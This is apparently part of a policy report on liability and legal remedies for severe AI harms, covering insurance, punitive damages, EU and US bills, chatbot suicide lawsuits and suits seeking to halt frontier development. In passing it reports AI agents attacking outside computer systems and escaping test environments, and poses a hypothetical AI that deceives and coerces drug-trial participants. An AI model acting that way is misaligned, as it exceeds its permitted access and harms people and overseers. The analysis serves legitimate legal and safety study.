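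Written reasons let the company start the right repair immediately, and they make it harder for officials to add new demands later. Some evidence, such as the text of a working jailbreak, may be too dangerous to publish. The authority could give it to the company and the court in confidence, and publish the test and the result.

Few judges can assess a laboratory trial or a cyberattack, so the court needs technical help. It could appoint an expert from outside both the company and the agency. Judges may defer too readily when officials invoke national security, but even a deferential court can notice that an order cites no evidence, or that the evidence is irrelevant to the statutory test.

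None of this helps much once a developer has published a model's weights. The authority has to use its power before then, so the law should require the developer to notify it in advance, perhaps by 30 days, and forbid publication until that period ends.

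## Designing liability for severe harm

An authority can suspend a dangerous model only if it notices the danger in time. Liability covers some of what officials miss, because a company that will have to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers itself. A simple formula shows how strong that reason is:

> expected liability = chance of harm × chance of being held liable × the smaller of the damages and the company's reachable assets

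Suppose a company's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year. But if a court can take only $20 billion from the company, and the victims have an even chance of winning, the company expects to pay 0.1% × 50% × $20 billion, or $10 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would not spend $11 million a year to remove the risk, even though doing so would save society an expected $100 million a year.

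As the law professor Gabriel Weil wrote in Noema, lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might owe, which means further harm costs it nothing. A company can make itself judgment-proof by releasing its riskiest model through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

A company is less likely to be held liable when causation is uncertain, as when an attacker may have used three companies' models and a textbook, then deleted the records. Liability is also harder to establish across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's responsibility may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

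In the worst cases, liability cannot be enforced because no court survives to hear the claim. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

### What each design changes

The table applies six designs to the same company. The odds are invented, and the negligence figure assumes that the company was careless.

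| Design | What changes in the example | Expected liability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Victims have a 50% chance of proving carelessness and causation | $10 million |
| Product liability | Victims have to prove a defect instead of carelessness, which raises the chance to 65% | $13 million |
| Strict liability | Victims have to prove only causation, which raises the chance to 80% | $16 million |
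| Compulsory insurance | A $20 billion policy doubles the money victims can reach | $20 million, half of it the insurer's |
| Cap with a state backstop | The company always pays, but never more than $16 billion | $16 million |
| Punitive damages after a near miss | A near miss is ten times as likely as the catastrophe, and adds $18 billion if the company is liable | $90 million on top of the original $10 million |

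Only the near-miss design brings the company's expected cost up to the full $100 million, and its numbers are the hardest to establish.

Most of the academic argument is about negligence and strict liability. American courts already apply strict liability to activities that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He also argues that courts deciding negligence look for a precaution the company should have taken, and that for some AI behaviour nobody knows of one.

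Ramakrishnan replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that releasing such a model can itself be careless. A drug company can breach its duty of care by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and a court could treat a model the same way.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but collect only part of the benefit. If the developer owed damages whenever somebody misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it would train the model to avoid the subject, and everyone else would lose useful advice. Weil would address this by subsidising beneficial AI. But a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse questions about doses, and no legislature is likely to subsidise individual answers.

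Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better when a company might go bankrupt, because a careful company can escape liability altogether. One of his examples involves a $200 billion catastrophe, a company with $5 billion in assets, and three possible safety programmes. The last two columns are calculated from his numbers.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Company's expected cost under strict liability, including the programme |
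|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic one. If courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, negligence does better than strict liability, because the company can spend $50 million and owe nothing. If courts instead require the comprehensive programme, the company saves $140 million by keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy. With $50 billion in assets, it would choose the comprehensive programme under strict liability, and under negligence too if courts required it. The company's assets can therefore matter more than the choice between the two rules.

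Product liability is often a compromise, since victims have to prove a defect but don't have to show who was careless. It fits some frontier risks badly. Ramakrishnan points out that it may not cover stolen weights or models that a company uses only internally.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance gives victims more money to claim, but a company that no longer bears the whole loss may take less care. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers counter this effect enough to reduce harm overall. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the answer.

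He thinks insurers can do the most good on catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers stop buying an unreliable product, but market pressure does much less to discourage a company from running a small risk of disaster. Insurers work hardest at prevention when they have a lot of money at risk and cover only a few companies. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its prices partly on an engineering score. Where insurers compete, rivals can copy the safety research one insurer paid for and undercut its prices.

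The liability rule also affects insurers' incentives. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers every developer could reduce its losses by keeping standards low across the industry. Strict liability gives the insurer more reason to prevent the harm.

Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including those involving weapons and critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies exclude. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. From conversations with insurers, he expects that a few might cover several hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6–10% of that amount, but that the market would probably fail well above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual,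 an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies share the risk.

At a premium of 10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, slightly more than Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Pricing the policy accurately would be harder than paying for it. Trout finds that insurers handle known dangers fairly well, even rare ones, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the pandemic's business closures caught them unprepared. Unforeseen failures of a general-purpose model could also catch them unprepared.

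The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make nuclear power insurable after private insurers refused to cover the first plants. Under the current version, a large plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total, and Congress decides how to handle any costs above it.

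Each nuclear operator has a reason to watch the others because it may have to pay for their accidents. Lawfare has published a related proposal for AI, "shared residual liability" among frontier developers. But the nuclear industry can spread the cost over more than 90 reactors, while five AI developers would each have to contribute $3.2 billion to reach $16 billion.

A cap also leaves the public to pay for the largest accidents. Tran questions whether governments should underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good. A cap weakens deterrence only slightly if the company could not have paid more anyway, but a $16 billion cap would remove most of the deterrent for a company worth a trillion dollars.

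### Do trillion-dollar valuations change the answer?

Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In mid-2025, a liability of that size would have bankrupted many start-ups, but Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid it. OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, and Anthropic, at about $60 billion, might have had to ask their investors for more money.

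Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it could owe, was not the industry's main problem. He gave more weight to the race for customers, overconfident founders, and the weak incentive to fund safety research that helps competitors just as much. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents.

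Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. A $20 billion judgment would be just over 1% of that, which strengthens Trout's conclusion for the largest developers. A higher valuation also makes ordinary liability a better deterrent. If the company in the first example had $1.75 trillion at stake, its expected liability would rise from $10 million to $50 million, and the remaining shortfall would be due entirely to the chance that the victims lose their case.

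But victims can't collect a company's market value. Shareholders don't have to pay its debts, and the share price would probably collapse after a catastrophe. High valuations therefore improve deterrence more than compensation. Even for deterrence, they are too small when the harm reaches several trillion dollars, and they don't help with a new developer that has few assets.

A $2 billion policy is about a tenth of 1% of Anthropic's value, so the insurer's power to refuse cover matters more than the payout. If a company can't legally operate without a policy, the insurer's approval becomes something like a private licence. This makes the ban on captive insurers more important, because the richest companies could most easily insure themselves and avoid outside scrutiny.

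### Paying for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe they created, while they can still afford to. If an AI system does a small harm that has the same causes as a possible catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and was lucky that it revealed the problem in a small way. Each patient's share of the punitive damages would be:

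> S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged by what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
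- EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

Weil supposes that the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If a court values eight billion lives at $10 million each, N is $80 billion. A patient who suffered $2 million of the $200 million in injuries would receive 1% of N, or $800 million, if the link to the catastrophe was of average strength, and $400 million if it was half as strong.

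The definition of CT needs more work. Weil calls it expected harm, but also says it is estimated by finding out how much harm the system has actually done. These differ if, say, there was a 10% chance that the trial would go wrong. If CT is the actual harm of $200 million, the awards total $80 billion, but the company's expected payment beforehand was only a tenth of that. If CT is the expected harm of $20 million, the company's expected payment is correct, but the awards total $800 billion, which almost no company could pay.

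Estimating N is harder still. Weil suggests using tests to estimate whether the model could cause each type of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. In an article that LawAI republished, he accepts that this is a "formidable epistemic challenge" but replies that regulators face it too. They do, but a regulator can ban a model based on a test result, while the jury has to set a dollar figure. If one expert puts the risk at one in a million and another at one in 100 million, the total award could be $80 billion or $800 million.

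A company might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train a model never to deceive patients in drug trials but leave the other causes of its deception untouched. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and argues that courts should give heavy weight to how closely the injury and the catastrophe are linked. Weil also concedes that the scheme can't deter catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by near misses. It therefore works better for AI agents that escape their test environments than for biological weapons, where the first successful misuse may be the catastrophe.

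American law is another obstacle because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil argues that state courts could change this themselves. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in the drug trial the ratio is 400 to one. A legislature could instead set a fixed payment for defined near misses, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. That would avoid the argument over N, but it would work much like a fine.

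### The new European directive and the bills in Congress

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Claimants still have to prove a defect and that it caused the damage, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company remains fully liable to the victim even if someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. The directive sets no cap on total liability.

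The directive has limits that matter for severe harms. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its network after an attack. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business. A company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Developers will probably use the defence often, because models regularly do things that nobody predicted.

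The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. If a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, courts could have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and anyone else the product directive leaves out must therefore rely on 27 different national laws.

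The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) is a similar state bill. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish enough about how the models work. Both federal bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them.

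### Two Illinois bills

OpenAI and Anthropic backed different bills in Illinois in 2026. OpenAI supported SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would create a safe harbour protecting companies that meet stated conditions from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or causes at least $1 billion in damage, through either a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting alone.

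A developer would be liable for such a harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The bill sets no minimum level of safety for the protocol. A developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

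This would produce strange results. A careless developer could owe damages if its model helped injure 99 people, but would owe nothing if it helped injure 100. The condition that the developer follow the protocol also ends at release, so a developer that then neglected the monitoring it had promised would lose its protection only if a court found the neglect reckless.

OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The company also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. A better argument for some protection is that nobody can insure an unlimited liability, and that a developer can't control everything its customers do. But the bill would remove liability even for amounts that a company could easily pay or insure.

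SB 3444 preserves liability for recklessness and for smaller harms, so Anthropic exaggerated when it called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil was fair in telling Munis that the bill offered near-total protection in exchange for "a very weak requirement".

Anthropic supported Illinois SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would forbid a large developer to use or deploy a frontier model if doing so posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk", much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its own plan, and the attorney general could read the unredacted report.

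Munis writes that SB 3261 would make developers liable for deaths, injuries and severe distress that their models cause to children, but the introduced text does not give victims a new right to sue. Only the attorney general could seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer. The bill does benefit victims by preserving their existing rights.

Neither bill has become law. The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the General Assembly's *SB3444* page, and the legislature passed SB 315 instead. SB 315 and its counterpart laws in California and New York give victims no new right to sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

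### Fitting liability to a red line

Crossing a red line should prove fault. American courts often treat a breach of a safety law as negligence if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm they suffered. The statute should state this rule and give victims the right to sue, because judges may otherwise decide that only the attorney general can enforce it. Ramakrishnan's objection about lost benefits is much weaker here, since the legislature has already decided that no benefit justifies the prohibited conduct.

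Victims would still have to connect the breach to their injuries. If a company releases a model that fails the laboratory trial with novices, and an attacker who used the model then makes a biological weapon, the court should presume that the model helped. The company could rebut this presumption with its own records. To make sure victims are paid, the insurer should have to compensate them first and then recover the money from the company.

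It is harder to decide whether staying behind the line should be a defence. A complete defence would make the worst permitted conduct the normal standard of care. Suppose a model makes novices 1.6 times as likely to succeed in the trial, and the limit is twice as likely. The developer may release the model, but could still be careless if it removed all the filters or ignored reports that users were trying to make weapons.

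Ball would give developers more protection than that. He thinks tort liability, the ordinary system of suing for damages, is a poor way to govern the transition to advanced AI. He would let developers opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies, which would check that a developer meets "a heightened standard of care". In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over its customers' misuse of its models.

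One argument for this exchange is that a private body could check each update to a model as it happens, whereas a court may take years to decide what care one version needed. The exchange would also reduce the pressure on developers to refuse harmless requests for fear of a lawsuit. It would require more of them than SB 3444, which would have let each company write its own standard.

Customer misuse includes biological attacks and many cyberattacks, so under this exchange victims of some of the worst harms would have no claim against the developer. If the private body was too lenient, only the victims would bear the losses. Ramakrishnan's strongest argument against relying on liability is that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their models, because a worrying test result can become evidence against them. This argument supports a more limited version of the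 exchange, because a required trial partly solves the problem by preventing the company from choosing not to test.

A drafter could therefore cap a company's liability to victims at the amount of its compulsory insurance, provided the company passes an independent trial, reports every result and acts on any new evidence of danger. A company that crossed the red line or hid a result would lose the cap and owe full damages.

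## What lawsuits can do under existing law

A frontier developer can already lose a lawsuit if its model hurts somebody, even where no red line exists. Most claims of this kind rest on negligence, and the claimant has to prove four things:

1. The developer had a duty to take reasonable care to protect people like the victim.
2. It did less than a careful developer would have done.
3. That failure caused the harm.
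4. The harm is of a kind that courts compensate, such as death, injury or damage to property.

Courts can require a company to take more care than is customary in its industry. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most of the industry did not supply radios. A court could likewise find that every AI developer tests too little.

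Lawsuits over near misses usually fail on the fourth point, loss. If a model escapes from a test but damages nothing, nobody has a loss to sue over, and courts don't treat fear of a future catastrophe as one.

A claimant can also rely on product liability, but only if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product.

### Speech, platforms and the user's crime

Developers can argue that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. It held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. But in 1997 another appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals, a concession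 no AI developer is likely to make. The speech defence should therefore be strongest for general information, and weaker when a model gives tailored instructions to someone who has revealed a plan to kill.

Platform immunity is a less promising defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims over information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer probably counts as at least partly responsible for creating them. The defence is stronger if the chatbot only repeats a web page.

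A developer's most important defence in cases of severe harm is that a user's crime breaks the chain of causation. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime by someone else relieves an earlier careless party of liability, unless the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For instance, a locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to a house can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. A developer that tests whether its model can help with weapons, and writes in its safety framework that it fears such misuse, will find it hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

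### The chatbot cases

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 the judge let most of her case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. As a trial court decision, the ruling does not bind other courts.

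Most of the later cases are against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025. OpenAI responded that he had misused ChatGPT and bypassed its safeguards. San Francisco courts are now coordinating 33 lawsuits against the company, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

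One of the 33 cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that ChatGPT led his son to believe someone of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his sessions with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group representing the family, filed this case and two others in October, all alleging negligence.

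Other claimants say ChatGPT's medical advice harmed them or their relatives. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medication keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A pastor in Florida alleges that its advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

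These cases suggest that judges will at least hear claims that a chatbot's design caused someone's death. They are much weaker evidence of how courts would handle claims over mass casualties. In each, the victim used the chatbot, the conversations may survive as evidence, and the family knows which company to sue. After a biological attack, the victims would have no relationship with the developer and might not know which model the attacker had used.

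Suppose the victims can prove only that a model makes novices r times as likely to succeed in an attack. If everyone who would have succeeded alone also succeeds with the model, the chance that a particular successful attacker needed it is (r − 1) ÷ r.

| How much more likely the model makes success | Chance that a successful attacker needed it |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (the central estimate from the 2025 laboratory trial) | 29% |
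| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 67% |

A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that causation is more likely than not. If a model exactly doubled novices' success, it would account for only half of their successes, so victims relying on statistics alone would lose, even though the biology red line proposed earlier would ban the model's general release. Some American courts use this calculation in cases about drugs and chemicals. Victims could win with a log showing that the model corrected the attacker's mistake, but the developer would hold that log. A red-line statute therefore needs a presumption that the model helped.

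Florida's suit against OpenAI deals more directly with mass violence. The complaint cites the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University among the tragedies in which ChatGPT was consulted or involved, according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). But Florida relies on its law against deceptive trade practices and on public nuisance, a claim over harm to the community. Unlike a victim's family suing over a death, the state doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused each one.

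### Suits that seek to stop development

The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026 and is also seeking to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 28 September, the department asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state's lawyers argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed such a limit and "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

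OpenAI then announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, because the company was already under pressure over its agents' attacks on outside systems. The court had not ruled on Florida's request by mid-November.

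Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same approach had won $942 million from Meta. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users and wants policies that cover the whole industry.

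In the most ambitious suit, filed in San Francisco on 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets private claimants seek a court order but not damages.

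The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI repeatedly improve itself;
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers could lose control of.

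They also claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with property, including computer systems.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the court order the nonprofits want. It would bar each defendant from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best one on the day of the complaint, and from letting AI systems run or direct research into more capable ones.

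Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies' leaders. The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also quote Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and list attacks by AI agents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

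Courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, and the companies' statements help to show that they foresaw severe harm. The statements are much weaker evidence that any particular model will cause it. Altman's remark predates ChatGPT by seven years, and Amodei also put the chance of AI going well at three in four. If companies begin to lose cases because of such warnings, executives will have a reason to keep their worries to themselves. The attacks on real computers are better evidence, because a court can establish what happened and who was harmed.

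Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed an answer by the following day.

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats. That may be enough. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue under this law because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, although money spent on preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

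The nuisance claim is harder. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous. But that paint was already on the walls, while the worst harms in this case have not happened yet. Other states read the doctrine more narrowly. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought nuisance law should not govern the sale of lawful products.

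The companies will probably also argue that the decision belongs to the legislature. California judges can decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to settle complex economic policy. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have banned only releases posing an unreasonable risk, and the nonprofits want a judge to go further and stop all more capable models, whether or not they are dangerous. The nonprofits can reply that SB 53, the California law that followed, doesn't permit catastrophic risks just because it doesn't forbid them. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent an AI disaster.

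"More capable" is also a poor legal test. A new model might write better software than the old one but be worse at biology, or it might be better at everything and much better at refusing dangerous requests. A court order has to make clear what it forbids, because a company that breaks it can be punished for contempt. A narrower order could bar the companies from testing hacking abilities on any system with a route to the internet until an independent expert had checked the containment. This would directly address the documented attacks, and a judge would find it much easier to grant.

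Some of the same companies also face a lawsuit for agreeing to slow down. AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A statutory limit would reduce this antitrust risk because companies obeying the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

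### Safety frameworks and company filings as evidence

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't create a right for victims to sue. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois Acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, but California's does not. California's Act lets only the attorney general seek penalties, though employees can sue if their company retaliates against them for whistleblowing.

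In California, a private claimant may be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which sometimes lets claimants rely on a breach of another statute that gives them no right to sue. A business that lost money because a developer ignored its own published safety framework might try this. The developer would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general, and a court could side with either.

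In all three states, a victim can probably still use the framework in an ordinary negligence case. American courts often admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though they don't usually treat those rules as decisive. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that doubles novices' success in the laboratory, and another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both then release a model that triples novices' success. The first developer's victims can show the jury that it broke its promise, while the second developer's victims have to use experts to persuade the jury that a careful company would have withheld the model.

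A lawyer could therefore advise a company to promise as little as the statute allows. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. It gave other reasons, but a company worried about lawsuits would have had an incentive to do the same. The rule from the tugboat case limits the benefit of vague promises, because a jury can demand more care than any developer offers. A drafter could limit it further by specifying what every framework must include, so that a company can't reduce its exposure by leaving out the important commitments.

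American securities law lets investors sue over material risks left out of offering documents, so companies have less freedom to play down danger when they sell shares. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite the amended registration statement that Anthropic filed on 10 November, two days before they sued. In it, Anthropic warned that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might exceed what the whole insurance industry could underwrite.

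That warning protects Anthropic against shareholders who might later complain that it hid the risk. But it helps injured people argue that the company foresaw a catastrophe and knew insurance might not cover their losses. It isn't an admission that a catastrophe is likely or that Anthropic has been careless. Companies tend to list remote dangers in these documents because leaving one out can be expensive.

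### How well courts can set hard limits

Courts can require a company to give claimants its internal emails and test results and let them question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. Most regulators of frontier AI in America lack this power. Lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s made millions of pages of internal documents public. A similar case against an AI developer could reveal whether managers had ignored a failed test, which an auditor chosen by the company might not report. But settlements often keep such evidence private.

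In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that judges applying old, general principles will usually govern new technology better than legislators writing special rules for it. He writes that legislators have to guess how the technology will develop, and that large companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Special rules also become outdated because agencies find them slow and risky to revise. General law applies to everyone, and judges can adjust it as they learn from each dispute.

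The argument for letting courts develop rules case by case is a good one when harms recur. After 33 cases about vulnerable users, judges will know far more about chatbot design than a legislator did in 2023, and each judgment can correct the last. The argument doesn't work for harms so severe that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

Even ordinary cases move slowly. Garcia's claim was settled without a trial almost two years after her son's death. Florida's case went to federal court after OpenAI argued that it raised questions of federal law, and the state had to ask for it to be sent back (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). By late September the case was back in the county where it began, but the main request was still undecided.

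A judge can act sooner by granting a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. The claimant usually has to show a good chance of winning and a risk of harm that money can't repair. The possible deaths of thousands of people would easily count as such harm, but a good chance of winning is difficult to show when no law forbids the model. An injunction also generally binds only the companies in the case. Even if the San Francisco plaintiffs won everything they asked for, a developer they hadn't sued could continue its work and overtake the five defendants.

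A settlement could reach further. If OpenAI settled with Florida and the other eight states, it might agree to outside testing of every new model, and it would probably apply the terms nationwide. The attorneys general would then have written something like a federal safety rule for one company, in private and without a vote. That may be better than no rule, but the terms would depend on what OpenAI would accept to end the case.

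Under a statutory red line, judges would decide whether a particular model failed the laboratory trial, using evidence that both sides could challenge. That task suits them better than deciding whether AI progress as a whole is a nuisance, which they could leave to the legislature. The statute could also let private groups ask for an urgent suspension when the government fails to act, if they have credible evidence that the model fails the trial.

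## Whether the limits bind governments too

A court that can order a company to suspend a model may have no power over an army or intelligence service that uses the same model. Governments want AI for some of the most serious purposes, including mass surveillance and choosing whom to kill, but the laws they have written mostly don't cover those purposes.

### How the laws exempt the state

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries, and it applies even to the Act's absolute bans. An intelligence service could therefore score citizens on their behaviour without breaking the ban on social scoring, if it did so only for national security. The word "exclusively" is the main limit, so the Act applies if the police borrow a military face-recognition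 system to look for burglars. But police and intelligence services often investigate the same people, and the Act doesn't define national security, so an agency has an incentive to label a doubtful project as security work.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, applies to public authorities and gives each state some choice over how to deal with private companies. But it doesn't cover national defence, and no state has to apply it to activities that protect "its national security interests". Those activities are still expected to respect international law and democratic institutions, but a state that relies on the exemption doesn't have to apply the convention's oversight rules to them.

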